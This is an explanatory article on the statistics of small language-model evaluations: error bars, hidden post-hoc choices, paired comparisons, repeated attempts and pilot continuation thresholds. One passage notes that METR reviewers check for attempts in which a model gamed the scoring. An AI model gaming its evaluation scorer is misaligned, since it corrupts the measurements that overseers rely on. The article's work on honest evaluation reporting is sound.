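# Reporting small evaluations of language models: pilot thresholds, changes made after the results, and runs left out

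## What is a small evaluation, and what can go wrong between running it and reporting it?

An evaluation of a language model is a test in which someone gives the model a set of questions or tasks, marks the results and reports how often it succeeded. Developers use such tests to compare versions of a model, buyers to choose between products, and safety researchers to judge whether a model can do something dangerous. The best-known test sets have hundreds or thousands of questions, but many newer ones have a few dozen. At that size, discarding one question or repeating the test once can change the conclusion. Part of the risk is chance, and the rest comes from decisions people make between the first answer and the published figure.

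No agreed number of questions separates small evaluations from large ones. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that the usual formula for error bars tends to understate the uncertainty in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They deliberately avoid naming an exact cut-off.

### From items to a score

An item is one question or task in the evaluation set. An attempt is one try by the model at one item, and a run is one pass through the whole set under fixed settings. The harness is the software that presents the items, gives the model any tools it may use (such as a command line or web browser) and records its answers.

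A scorer then decides whether each answer counts as a success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes three kinds of scorer. A program can compare the answer with a key or test whether code runs. This is fast and repeatable, but it may reject a good answer in an unexpected form. Another language model can grade free-form work against written criteria, though its grades vary and need to be checked against human ones. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

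The score is the number of successes divided by the denominator, the number of items or attempts that count. People choose the rules for what is a success and which items or attempts count.

A model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Evaluators therefore often make several attempts per item.

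METR makes six attempts at each task. By its account, staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose its tools and fix spurious failures, and then move to a separate, larger test set. The thousand or so attempts should take about a day, but staff restart them when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Afterwards, reviewers look for attempts in which the model gamed the scoring, and they re-score some. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. None of this is improper, but it means that even a careful evaluator makes many judgement calls after seeing how the model behaves.

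### Why so many evaluations are small

Good test questions are expensive to produce. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million. Models have largely mastered the big, cheap sets of school-level questions, so evaluators have moved to specialist material, and the sets have shrunk. AIME, a mathematics competition also used to test models, has 15 problems. A tool-use test from the software company LangChain has 20 questions, which ask the model to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. MLE-Bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions. Larger sets can also become small when divided into categories. FrontierMath has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems.

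Long tasks are scarcer still. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a human expert needs) at which a model should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite released that January had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had no measured human time for 26 of those 31 and used estimates. Only five tasks in that suite reached 16 hours, and METR later warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has since added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

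The total number of tasks can therefore make an evaluation look more informative than it is. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online critique from April 2026, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take a person under four minutes. Those tasks reveal almost nothing about the model's limit; the information comes from the few tasks it sometimes fails. The critique asks why METR does not simply pay for more long tasks. One reply below it says that several researcher-years went into timing people on two of the task sets, and that this work is still incomplete.

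Grading can also keep an evaluation small, because scoring thousands of items by hand is impractical. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its own researchers had to score the designs (they found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America).

Anthropic recommends that teams beginning to build an AI agent start with 20 to 50 simple tasks, arguing that early changes to a product have large effects, which a small sample can reveal. This reasoning holds for large effects, but it doesn't support a claim that one mature model beats another by a few percentage points.

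### A running example

In an invented example, a team writes test items in a specialist field to find out how well a model handles them. The team starts with a pilot (a small preliminary run) of 10 items and sets a continuation threshold, which is that it will run the main evaluation only if the model gets at least 6 right. In the main evaluation, the model gets 28 of 40 items right, and the team reports 70%.

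A reader of that report sees two numbers and a percentage. Out of the reader's sight, the team could have done any of the following:

- seen the pilot fall short at 5, reworded the prompt and run the pilot again until it reached 6
- dropped items that looked awkward once the model had failed them
- added items after seeing the first score
- run the 40 items again because something seemed off
- relaxed or tightened the rule for a correct answer
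- made several runs and reported one.

Each step may have a decent reason behind it. Here is what a few of them do to the score, with invented but modest changes:

| What the team does after seeing the results | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Adds ten easier items, of which the model gets nine right | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Accepts two near misses as correct | 30 of 40 (75%) |
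| Drops three failed items as ambiguous | 28 of 37 (76%) |
| Drops three failed items and accepts two near misses | 30 of 37 (81%) |

Five small decisions about individual items take the model from 70% to 81%, and it has not answered a single new question.

Picking the best of several runs is different because it exploits chance. Suppose the model's true success rate is 60% and each attempt is an independent draw at that rate. The model will score 28 or more out of 40 in about 13% of runs, so the best of five runs will reach at least 28 about half the time. Real runs on the same items vary less, because a model passes some items every time and fails others every time, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. The best run still tends to overstate the true rate.

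### Five statistical terms

The 40 items represent all the similar items the team might have written, and the team wants to know the model's true success rate on that wider collection. A confidence interval is a range, calculated from the data, that shows how far the observed score may lie from the true rate. For 28 out of 40, one standard method gives a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 82%. The "95%" means that if many teams repeated the exercise with fresh items, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. As Bowyer and colleagues note, people commonly misread it as a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside this particular range.

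A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming nothing interesting is happening. Suppose "nothing interesting" means that the model's true rate is 50%. The model would then get 28 or more out of 40 right in about 0.8% of repetitions, so the p-value is 0.008. The p-value is not the probability that the true rate is 50%. Many researchers call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05.

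The false-positive rate is how often a procedure reports an effect when there is none. For a single test at the 0.05 threshold, it is at most 5%. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive rises to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), and with twenty it rises to 64%. Repeated analyses of the same answers overlap, so the rate still rises, but more slowly.

Researchers do confirmatory work when they test a claim they fixed before seeing the data, and exploratory work when they search the data for claims. If the team notices after the main evaluation that the model got all nine chemistry items right, that finding is exploratory. It may be well worth reporting, but when there are enough subgroups to look through, one will often look impressive by luck, so the team would need new chemistry items to confirm the result.

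### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists call the hidden choices in the example "researcher degrees of freedom". These are the many decisions about collecting, analysing and reporting data that a researcher could defend either way, and could therefore make in favour of a result they want. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, counts them among the main causes of psychology's replication crisis. A large 2015 project repeated published studies and found statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals.

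Vaccaro has catalogued the equivalent choices for experiments on language models, including the model version, the setting that controls randomness, how much text the model may produce before it must answer, the prompt wording, how to treat refusals, and whether to retry a failed attempt. Three prompt wordings, two scoring rules, two policies on refusals and two on attempts that run out of time make 24 versions of the team's 40-item evaluation, of which the report describes one.

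To show the size of the effect, Vaccaro tested whether models exhibit anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She crossed nine models with different framings, anchors, questions and outlier rules, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. These results probably overstate the problem for a typical evaluation, for two reasons. The nine models may really differ from one another, in which case not all of the spread is arbitrary. Anchoring is also a behaviour with no answer key, unlike a mathematics problem.

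Evidence from capability testing points the same way, though less dramatically. METR's method leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, but that such choices barely affect the pace of improvement over time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts more weight on the choice of tasks than on the analysis. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one older GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributed the shifts mainly to the new task mix and to random noise, and it published the old and new figures side by side, which lets others discuss the changes.

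These problems are worse for language models than for studies of people because experiments on models are easier to repeat. A psychologist who wants to try another version of an experiment must recruit and pay participants, satisfy an ethics board and wait. Vaccaro observes that trying another configuration of a model takes seconds and costs pennies. She regards conventional benchmarks as safer because everyone uses the same fixed questions and the same measure. A small home-made evaluation lacks that protection, since the same few people write the items, the prompt and the scoring rule. Rerunning old items takes them far less work than writing new ones, so the easy response to a disappointing score is to try the same 40 items again. Long agent tasks are a partial exception, because few teams will run a full set of attempts a dozen times without a good reason when each set takes a week or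 two.

Small evaluations are also inexpensive to check, since any sceptic can rerun the experiment if the code is published. But Vaccaro argues that a rerun reproduces only the final version and doesn't show which versions the researchers tried and abandoned.

### Error, unnoticed flexibility and deliberate selection

A misleading score can come about in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

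The most familiar problem is honest error. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether a model can reproduce published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the scoring program rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. The first score was plainly wrong, but the second reflects changed conditions as well as corrected mistakes, and it is hard to separate their effects. People also look hardest for bugs when a score disappoints them. A team that inspects only the failures will find the items on which the scorer was too strict and miss those on which it was too lenient.

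That lopsided search is a case of unnoticed flexibility, which can happen without cheating and even when researchers run only one analysis. They make a reasonable choice at each step, but they make it after seeing the results, and different results would have led them to different reasonable choices. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. In the running example, the team may sincerely believe that the three items it dropped were ambiguous, but it matters more whether it would have dropped them if the model had answered them correctly.

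Deliberate selection means, for example, making five runs and publishing the best as though it were the only one. To a reader, it can look the same as the innocent cases. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before settling on one. This may be normal development work, but it raises the risk of a false positive if the researcher kept that prompt because it gave the expected answer. Readers can allow for the fifteen prompts only if the report mentions them.

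## How much can a result on a few dozen items show?

Suppose the team in the running example made none of those choices, and its 28 of 40 comes from a single untouched run. The score still depends partly on which items the team happened to write. A confidence interval allows for that luck, but there are several ways to calculate one, and on a few dozen items they can give very different results.

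The basic formulas all assume that the items are independent draws from the larger set the team is interested in, and that the team fixed the number of items at 40 in advance instead of checking the score as it went along. Below, s is the number of successes, n is the number of items, p̂ is the observed score (s/n), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

### Four formulas

Most published error bars use the Wald interval, which treats the score as if it followed a bell curve:

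p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For a score of 28 out of 40, the standard error is 0.072, so the 95% interval is 70% plus or minus 14 percentage points. The standard error is estimated from the observed score, which makes the interval unreliable when the score is near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 40 items, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though 40 failures don't prove that the model can never succeed.

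The Wilson interval reverses the reasoning. It takes each possible true rate, works out how much scores would vary at that rate, and keeps the rate if the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two limits:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The extra terms pull the centre of the interval towards 50% and stop it from collapsing or running past 100%.

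The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a model would get 28 or more right only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the true rate at which a model would get 28 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. Intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are usually wider than necessary.

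The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then updates on the results. After s successes in n items, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), here Beta(29, 13), and the interval is its middle 95%. A reader who accepts the starting assumption can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval, which isn't a valid reading of an ordinary confidence interval.

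| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 40 | 55.8% to 84.2% | 54.6% to 81.9% | 53.5% to 83.4% | 54.5% to 81.9% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% | 0.1% to 8.6% |
| 49 of 50 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% | 89.4% to 99.9% | 89.6% to 99.5% |

For the team's 28 of 40, the choice of formula for the confidence interval hardly matters. The result rules out true rates of 50% and 90% but leaves open most of the rates between them. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so the team would need about 160 items to halve it.

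A safety team testing whether a model can do something dangerous hopes for a score of 0 of 40. But a model that succeeds on one such task in eleven could still score 0 of 40.

The 49 of 50 result comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026), which gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved all but one. The Wald interval for this result extends past 100%. The Wilson interval, about 90% to 99.6%, supports a claim that the model solves roughly nine in ten such problems or more, but it is compatible with a failure rate of either one in ten or one in two hundred. The organisers invited experts they knew, and some fields yield checkable calculations more readily than others, so the wider collection of problems that these 50 represent is narrower than theoretical physics. The interval also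 assumes that the answer key is correct, although the organisers revised several reference answers after Astra's answers differed from them.

### Which intervals keep their promise

Bowyer and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated evaluations, in which the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 100% and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Then they counted how often each interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, the 95% Wald interval missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level even in the small datasets, while Clopper-Pearson intervals contained the true rate more often than stated. For a single model on independent items, they recommend Wilson or the Beta posterior, each of which takes a line or two of code.

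A larger set of simulations makes the Wald interval look worse still. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and built the results into a free software package, evalstats. For pass/fail scores, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate this often:

| Items | Wald | Bootstrap | Wilson | Wald, on samples from real benchmarks |
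|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 69% | 96% | 85% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 96% | 91% |
| 50 | 88% | 88% | 95% | 93% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% | 95% | 95% |

The simulated figures are so low partly because seven of the twelve true rates that Arawjo chose lie within ten points of 0 or 100%, where the Wald interval is weakest. A model with a true rate of 95% gets a perfect score on 40 items about 13% of the time. Each perfect score produces a zero-width interval that misses the true rate, so coverage falls to about 87%. At a true rate of 70%, coverage on 40 items is about 93%. The Wald interval's coverage therefore falls slightly short in the middle of the range and well short near the ends, where strong models now score on many tests and where scores on dangerous-capability tests often start.

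The bootstrap, though often considered robust, is unreliable for samples this small. It draws thousands of new samples, with replacement, from the items the team has, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores. If the model failed all 40 items, every new sample also consists of failures, so the interval has zero width, as the Wald interval does. Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The smooth bootstrap, a variant, reaches the stated coverage for graded scores, but its intervals become too wide as the sample grows.

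evalstats reports no statistics at all below 15 items. This floor is partly a matter of judgement: Arawjo describes it as loosely informed by the simulations, and the Wilson interval behaves well at smaller sizes. But an accurate interval can still be useless. For 6 correct out of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 31% to 83%.

### When another model marks the answers

These intervals assume the marking is correct. If a language model does the marking, its mistakes add error that intervals on the raw scores don't account for. Arawjo shows this with 860 student essays on four topics. Trained human raters had given the topics nearly equal average marks (p = 0.47 for any difference). Six language models marked the same essays, and their averaged marks agreed with the human marks at a level conventionally called "substantial agreement". But a standard test on the models' marks found a difference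 between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models had marked one topic too high.

A judge that agrees closely with humans can still produce a false difference between groups. Agreement is measured on individual essays, but a comparison between groups depends on whether the judge's errors favor one group over the other. With enough essays, even a slight bias of this kind looks statistically significant. In Arawjo's simulations of pass/fail marking, a heavily biased judge produced false positives about 37% of the time, instead of 5%, despite a level of agreement with humans that would normally count as excellent (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81). On graded scales, the risk was often highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90.

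Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference as the remedy. People mark a random subset of the answers, and the analyst measures the average gap between their marks and the model's. The analyst then shifts the model's overall average by that gap and widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in the gap. In the essay example, with 30 human-marked essays per topic, the corrected test raised a false alarm in 5% of 300 repetitions, which is the intended rate. The method needs at least 15 human marks per group and preferably 30. On a 40-item evaluation, people might as well mark everything, as Arawjo advises whenever the full set is small enough.

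### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose the team runs a second model on its 40 items and it gets 34 right. The Wilson intervals are 55% to 82% for the first model and 71% to 93% for the second. Because the intervals overlap, many readers would conclude that the evaluation can't distinguish the two models.

Two models' scores can differ significantly although their 95% confidence intervals overlap, even when the models answer different items. Chance errors in two independent scores partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. If the intervals have the same half-width, a gap between their centres of about 1.4 half-widths is significant at the 0.05 level, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches two half-widths.

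When the models answer the same items, there is a stronger reason. Each interval allows for the possibility that the team happened to write easy or hard items, but this luck affects both models alike. Items that both pass or both fail reveal nothing about which is better. The evidence lies in the items on which they disagree, and if the models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. An exact test (the exact form of McNemar's test) calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did. With d disagreements, of which the less favoured model wins m, the p-value is

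p = 2 × [C(d,0) + C(d,1) + … + C(d,m)] / 2ᵈ

where C(d,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from d. (If the split is even, p is 1.) Scores of 28 and 34 can hide very different patterns:

| Both right | Only first model right | Only second model right | Both wrong | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 24 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 0.18 |

If the two models disagree on six items and all six favour the second model, the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven is 2 × 1/64, or about 3%. If they disagree on fourteen items and split them 4 to 10, that probability is about one in six. The models' scores and their separate intervals are identical in the two cases, so a report that gives only the scores omits what readers need to tell them apart, which is the number of disagreements and how they split.

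Arawjo prefers the mid-p test, a variant that counts only half the probability of the observed split, because the exact test is overcautious on small samples. The mid-p test gives 0.016 and 0.12 for the two patterns. The choice of test matters in borderline cases such as a 5–0 split, where the exact p is 0.06 and the mid-p is 0.03, so a team should pick its test before it sees the split.

An interval for the difference is more informative than a p-value. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of answers. Arawjo criticises it for deteriorating beyond about 125 items, probably because it draws 10,000 random guesses at the true rates and weights them by how well they fit the data, and fewer guesses fit as data accumulate. This hardly matters at 40 items, since Arawjo's simulations show that, for every size up to 100, the Bayesian interval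 contains the true difference at least as often as it should on average. Arawjo favours the Bonett-Price interval, which has a better worst case and can be calculated by hand. It adds one to the number of items that each model alone answered correctly and two to the total number of items, then applies a Wald-type formula to the paired counts. For the 0–6 split, it puts the second model ahead by 2 to 27 percentage points. For the 4–10 split, it runs from 4 points behind to 32 ahead.

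The physics results show that two agents scoring near the top of a test may differ on too few problems to be ranked. Chandra and colleagues report that Astra, with web access, solved 49 of the 50 problems, including every one that any other agent solved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, so the two differed on three problems, all in Astra's favour. The exact p-value is 0.25, which is too weak to rank them. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, so it differed from Astra on 15 problems, again all in Astra's favour. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than once in ten thousand times.

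Choosing among many candidates takes even more data. Arawjo had a small model sort 120 customer-support tickets using eight prompts, then repeatedly drew 20 tickets to simulate a small evaluation. In 43% of draws, the prompt that scored highest on the 20 tickets was not the best one. After a correction for comparing all 28 pairs of prompts, 20 tickets were enough to rule out the worst prompt in 3% of draws, and 80 tickets were enough in 97%.

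### More items or more attempts?

A team that finds its interval too wide can write more items or run the old ones again. Running them again is much cheaper, but it removes only one of two kinds of luck. If a model makes k attempts at each of n items, the standard error of its average score is

√((B + W/k) / n)

B is the variance between items, or how much the model's chance of success differs from one item to the next. W is the average variance within an item, or how much the model's results vary across attempts at the same item. Making more attempts at each item reduces the effect of W, but reducing the effect of B requires more items.

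Imagine that the team's model always passes 20 of the 40 items, always fails 4, and passes the other 16 half the time. Its expected score is 28, B is 0.11 and W is 0.10. The approximate 95% margins are then as follows:

| Design | Total attempts | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 items, one attempt each | 40 | ±14 points |
| 40 items, five attempts each | 200 | ±11 points |
| 40 items, unlimited attempts | unlimited | ±10 points |
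| 200 items, one attempt each | 200 | ±6 points |

A common mistake is to use n = 200 in the margin-of-error formula after running 40 items five times. This gives ±6, which would be the margin for 200 separate items, but the true margin is ±11.

Repeated attempts help much more if the team cares only about these 40 items. In AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication summarised in NIST's *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger universe of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, B drops out of the formula. In the example, one attempt per item gives a margin of ±10 points and five attempts give ±4. The same 200 attempts therefore justify a fairly precise statement about the 40 items but only a vague one about the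 field, which is what most readers want to know about.

Repeated attempts also show how consistent a model is, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on it, and a handful may be enough. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a flexible statistical model to repeated trials of a single AI system. Its estimates from five trials per task were close to a reference based on 80.

Writing new items helps less when they resemble the old ones. If the 40 items consist of five questions on each of eight documents, a model that misreads a document may fail all five of its questions. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent items is the total number of items divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the 40 items carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the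 Wilson interval for 70% widens to 47% to 86%.

Something like this happened in the physics evaluation, where the open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web access but only 21 with it. Chandra and colleagues trace most of the difference to a set of linked problems in electronic structure theory. The agent with web access made an early sign error that carried through the set, so one mistake counted as several failures. The usual adjustment for grouped items, clustered standard errors, works poorly on small evaluations. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every size tested.

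### What mixed models add and assume

AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators consider a more ambitious tool, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it splits the log-odds of a correct answer into two parts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model + easiness of the item

A mixed model treats the items' easiness values as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve along with the language models' abilities. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fitted mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower intervals.

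NIST's analysis also yields information that an average hides. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies. Their results varied more from question to question on the table set, and more between attempts at the same question on the fallacy set. An evaluator with money for only one improvement to each set would add questions to the first and run more attempts per question on the second. Difficulty estimates can also point to faulty items. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to the difficulty estimated from the models' results.

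The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and NIST claims the advantage only for statistical models that fit the data well. Abilities and difficulties must add up on the log-odds scale, and difficulties must roughly follow a bell curve. A team can check some of this on a large benchmark, but with 40 items it could easily miss that half are very easy and half are nearly impossible. The method also needs repeated information about each item, from several language models or several attempts. If one language model makes one attempt at each of 40 items, the team can't distinguish hard items from unlucky attempts, and the mixed model can't improve on the Wilson interval. Arawjo reports that the NIST team sees limits to what any conventional method can do for very small benchmarks.

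Mixed models can include the harness as well. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 attempts by AI agents on 22 benchmarks, several of which have 50 tasks or fewer. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would hold up perfectly under new conditions. Rankings of complete systems (a model together with its harness) scored 0.94 or more, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models suit some harnesses better than others. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can rise no higher than

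M / (M + H/h)

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, H is the variance due to the fit between model and harness, and h is the number of harnesses. For the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. If the team runs its 40 items in a single harness, the result describes that combination, and another 400 items wouldn't change this.

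### The statistics to report

Guidance from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute now asks evaluators for confidence intervals, but Arawjo points out that it gives no method for small samples. A small evaluation should report at least:

- the count as well as the percentage (28 of 40, one attempt per item)
- a 95% interval with its method (Wilson, 55% to 82%), and whether it refers to these items or to a wider collection
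- for repeated attempts, the number per item, how many items the model passed always, sometimes and never, and an interval that treats each item's average as one observation
- for related items, the number of groups and the size of the largest
- for two models on the same items, the four counts (both right, only one right, only the other right, both wrong), with an interval or test for the difference and the number of comparisons made
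- for answers marked by a language model, the size of the human-marked sample, how the team chose it, and the corrected score.

For the running example, one sentence can cover most of this: "The model answered 28 of 40 independently written items correctly, with one attempt at each (70%; 95% Wilson interval for similar items, 55% to 82%)."

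## How should a pilot decide whether the full evaluation goes ahead?

The team in the running example ran its 40-item evaluation only because the model had first got at least 6 of 10 pilot items right. Whether that rule was sensible depends on what the team hoped to learn from the pilot. Ten items are usually enough to find out whether the software is broken, but too few to learn much about how good the model is.

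### What ten items can test

A pilot is best at finding large, obvious faults, such as a harness that crashes, a scorer that rejects correct answers because of their formatting, or a model that runs out of time on every item. A fault that affects half of all attempts will almost certainly appear in a ten-item pilot. The chance is 89% for a fault that affects a fifth of attempts, but only 40% for one that affects a twentieth.

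A pilot can also show that the items are far too easy or too hard, though even this check is rough. A model with a true success rate of 90% will solve all ten pilot items about a third of the time, so a perfect pilot score doesn't prove that the model would solve everything in the main evaluation.

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, ran a 150-response pilot before a study of whether longer reasoning makes language models worse at questions that nobody can settle. The study needed easy control questions. One candidate was 47 × 83, which Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, got right in only one of 15 attempts. Bogdan then wrote 12 multiplication items at four levels of difficulty and used the six easiest as arithmetic controls in the full study. Fifteen attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy, but they were enough to show that the question was not easy for it.

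The same pilot would be a poor guide to the size of an effect. Suppose the team's model has a true rate of 60%. Pilots in which it gets at least 6 out of 10 right will average 70%, because the threshold removes the pilots with lower scores. The team assumes the true rate is 70% and plans a main evaluation to show that the model beats 50%. If the evaluation has 40 items and the model must get at least 26 right, a model with a true rate of 70% would succeed 81% of the time, but the team's model will succeed only 32% of the time.

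Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues describe the same problem in psychology in *What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research*. They cite simulations by Albers and Lakens in which researchers followed up only promising pilots and trusted the effect sizes from those pilots, and the main studies tended to be too small. Seetahul and colleagues accept that a small pilot can be enough when a method is worth using only if its effect is easy to notice.

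A low pilot score may not be a good reason to stop an evaluation. A cancer drug that helps almost nobody in a first group of patients should not be given to a larger group, but a language model that does badly on ten items harms no one by attempting 40 more, and its low score may be what a reader wants to know. If teams finish and publish evaluations only after good pilots, published results will make models look more capable than they are. Stopping after a poor pilot is even worse when the items test a dangerous capability, since a score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as high as 28% (the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval).

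A minimum score for the pilot makes sense when a lower score would make the full evaluation uninformative or not worth running. For example, if a team wants to compare two prompts and the model fails nearly every item with either, 40 items of the same difficulty won't show which prompt is better. For most other purposes, the team should set thresholds for the procedure instead, such as the share of attempts that finish and the share of answers that the scorer marks as a human would.

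### Where continuation thresholds come from

Continuation thresholds come from medicine, where they are called progression criteria. Before a large randomised trial, researchers often run a small one to find out whether they can recruit patients, keep them in the study and deliver the treatment as planned. They decide beforehand what results would justify the full trial, such as at least half of eligible patients agreeing to take part.

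In 2016 the CONSORT group, which maintains the standard checklist for reporting clinical trials, published an extension for pilot and feasibility trials. The group asks researchers to report any criteria they set in advance for deciding whether to run the full trial, explain the pilot's size, and say what its results imply for the full trial, including any proposed changes. It recommends against formal tests of whether the treatment works, because a pilot is usually too small for them.

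With a single cut-off of 6, scores of 5 out of 10 and 0 out of 10 lead to the same decision, so many trial researchers prefer three bands: stop, amend and go. The team could go ahead at 6 or more and stop at 3 or fewer. At 4 or 5, it would fix any faults it could identify and run one more pilot on ten new items, again requiring 6. Even if the fixes make no difference, a model with a true rate of 70% would then pass 97% of the time, instead of 85% with the single cut-off, but a model with a true rate of 50% would pass 55% of the time instead of 38%.

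The best-known threshold on success rates comes from a two-stage design that Richard Simon, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, published in 1989 for early trials of cancer drugs. The researcher chooses a response rate too low to be interesting and a higher one worth pursuing, then sets two error rates. These are the chance of accepting a drug whose true response rate is the lower one and the chance of rejecting a drug whose true rate is the higher one.

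With rates of 50% and 70% and error rates of at most 5% and 20%, Simon's "optimal" design starts with 15 patients. If 8 or fewer respond, the trial ends. Otherwise it continues to 43 patients in total, and the drug counts as promising only if at least 27 of them respond. When the true rate is 50%, the trial ends after the first stage 70% of the time and needs 23.5 patients on average, the fewest of any two-stage design with the same error limits. A "minimax" version reduces the largest possible trial to 37 patients, but its first stage needs 23.

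Evaluators can use Simon's design unchanged, with items in place of patients. Its main lesson is to choose the first and final cut-offs together. The team had a rule for judging its pilot results but none for its main results, so nobody can calculate the error rates of the whole procedure.

### What a threshold of 6 out of 10 lets through

The pilot rule is easy to analyse on its own. The last column of the table below combines the ten items from a pilot that passed with 40 new ones.

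| True rate | Pilots that pass | Average score of passing pilots | Expected score after pooling with 40 new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 64% | 45% |
| 50% | 38% | 66% | 53% |
| 60% | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| 70% | 85% | 74% | 71% |

The rule rejects about one in seven models at 70% and passes more than a third of those at 50%. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, recommend simulating such a rule on good and bad cases, and adopting it only if good cases pass at least 90% of the time and bad ones at most 10%. The team's rule fails this standard even for telling 40% from 70%. The smallest pilot that would meet it for that comparison has 19 items and a threshold of 11. Telling 50% from 70% to the same standard would take about 40 items, as many as the main evaluation has.

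A weak filter is not necessarily harmful. Suppose the team tests whether its model beats 50% and requires 26 of the 40 main items. A model whose true rate is exactly 50% will reach 26 about 4% of the time. But it gets past the pilot only 38% of the time, so only 1.5% of such projects end with a false positive. A rule that can stop a project for poor results, and do nothing else, cannot raise this overall rate. (Stopping the main evaluation early because the results look good is different, and does raise it.)

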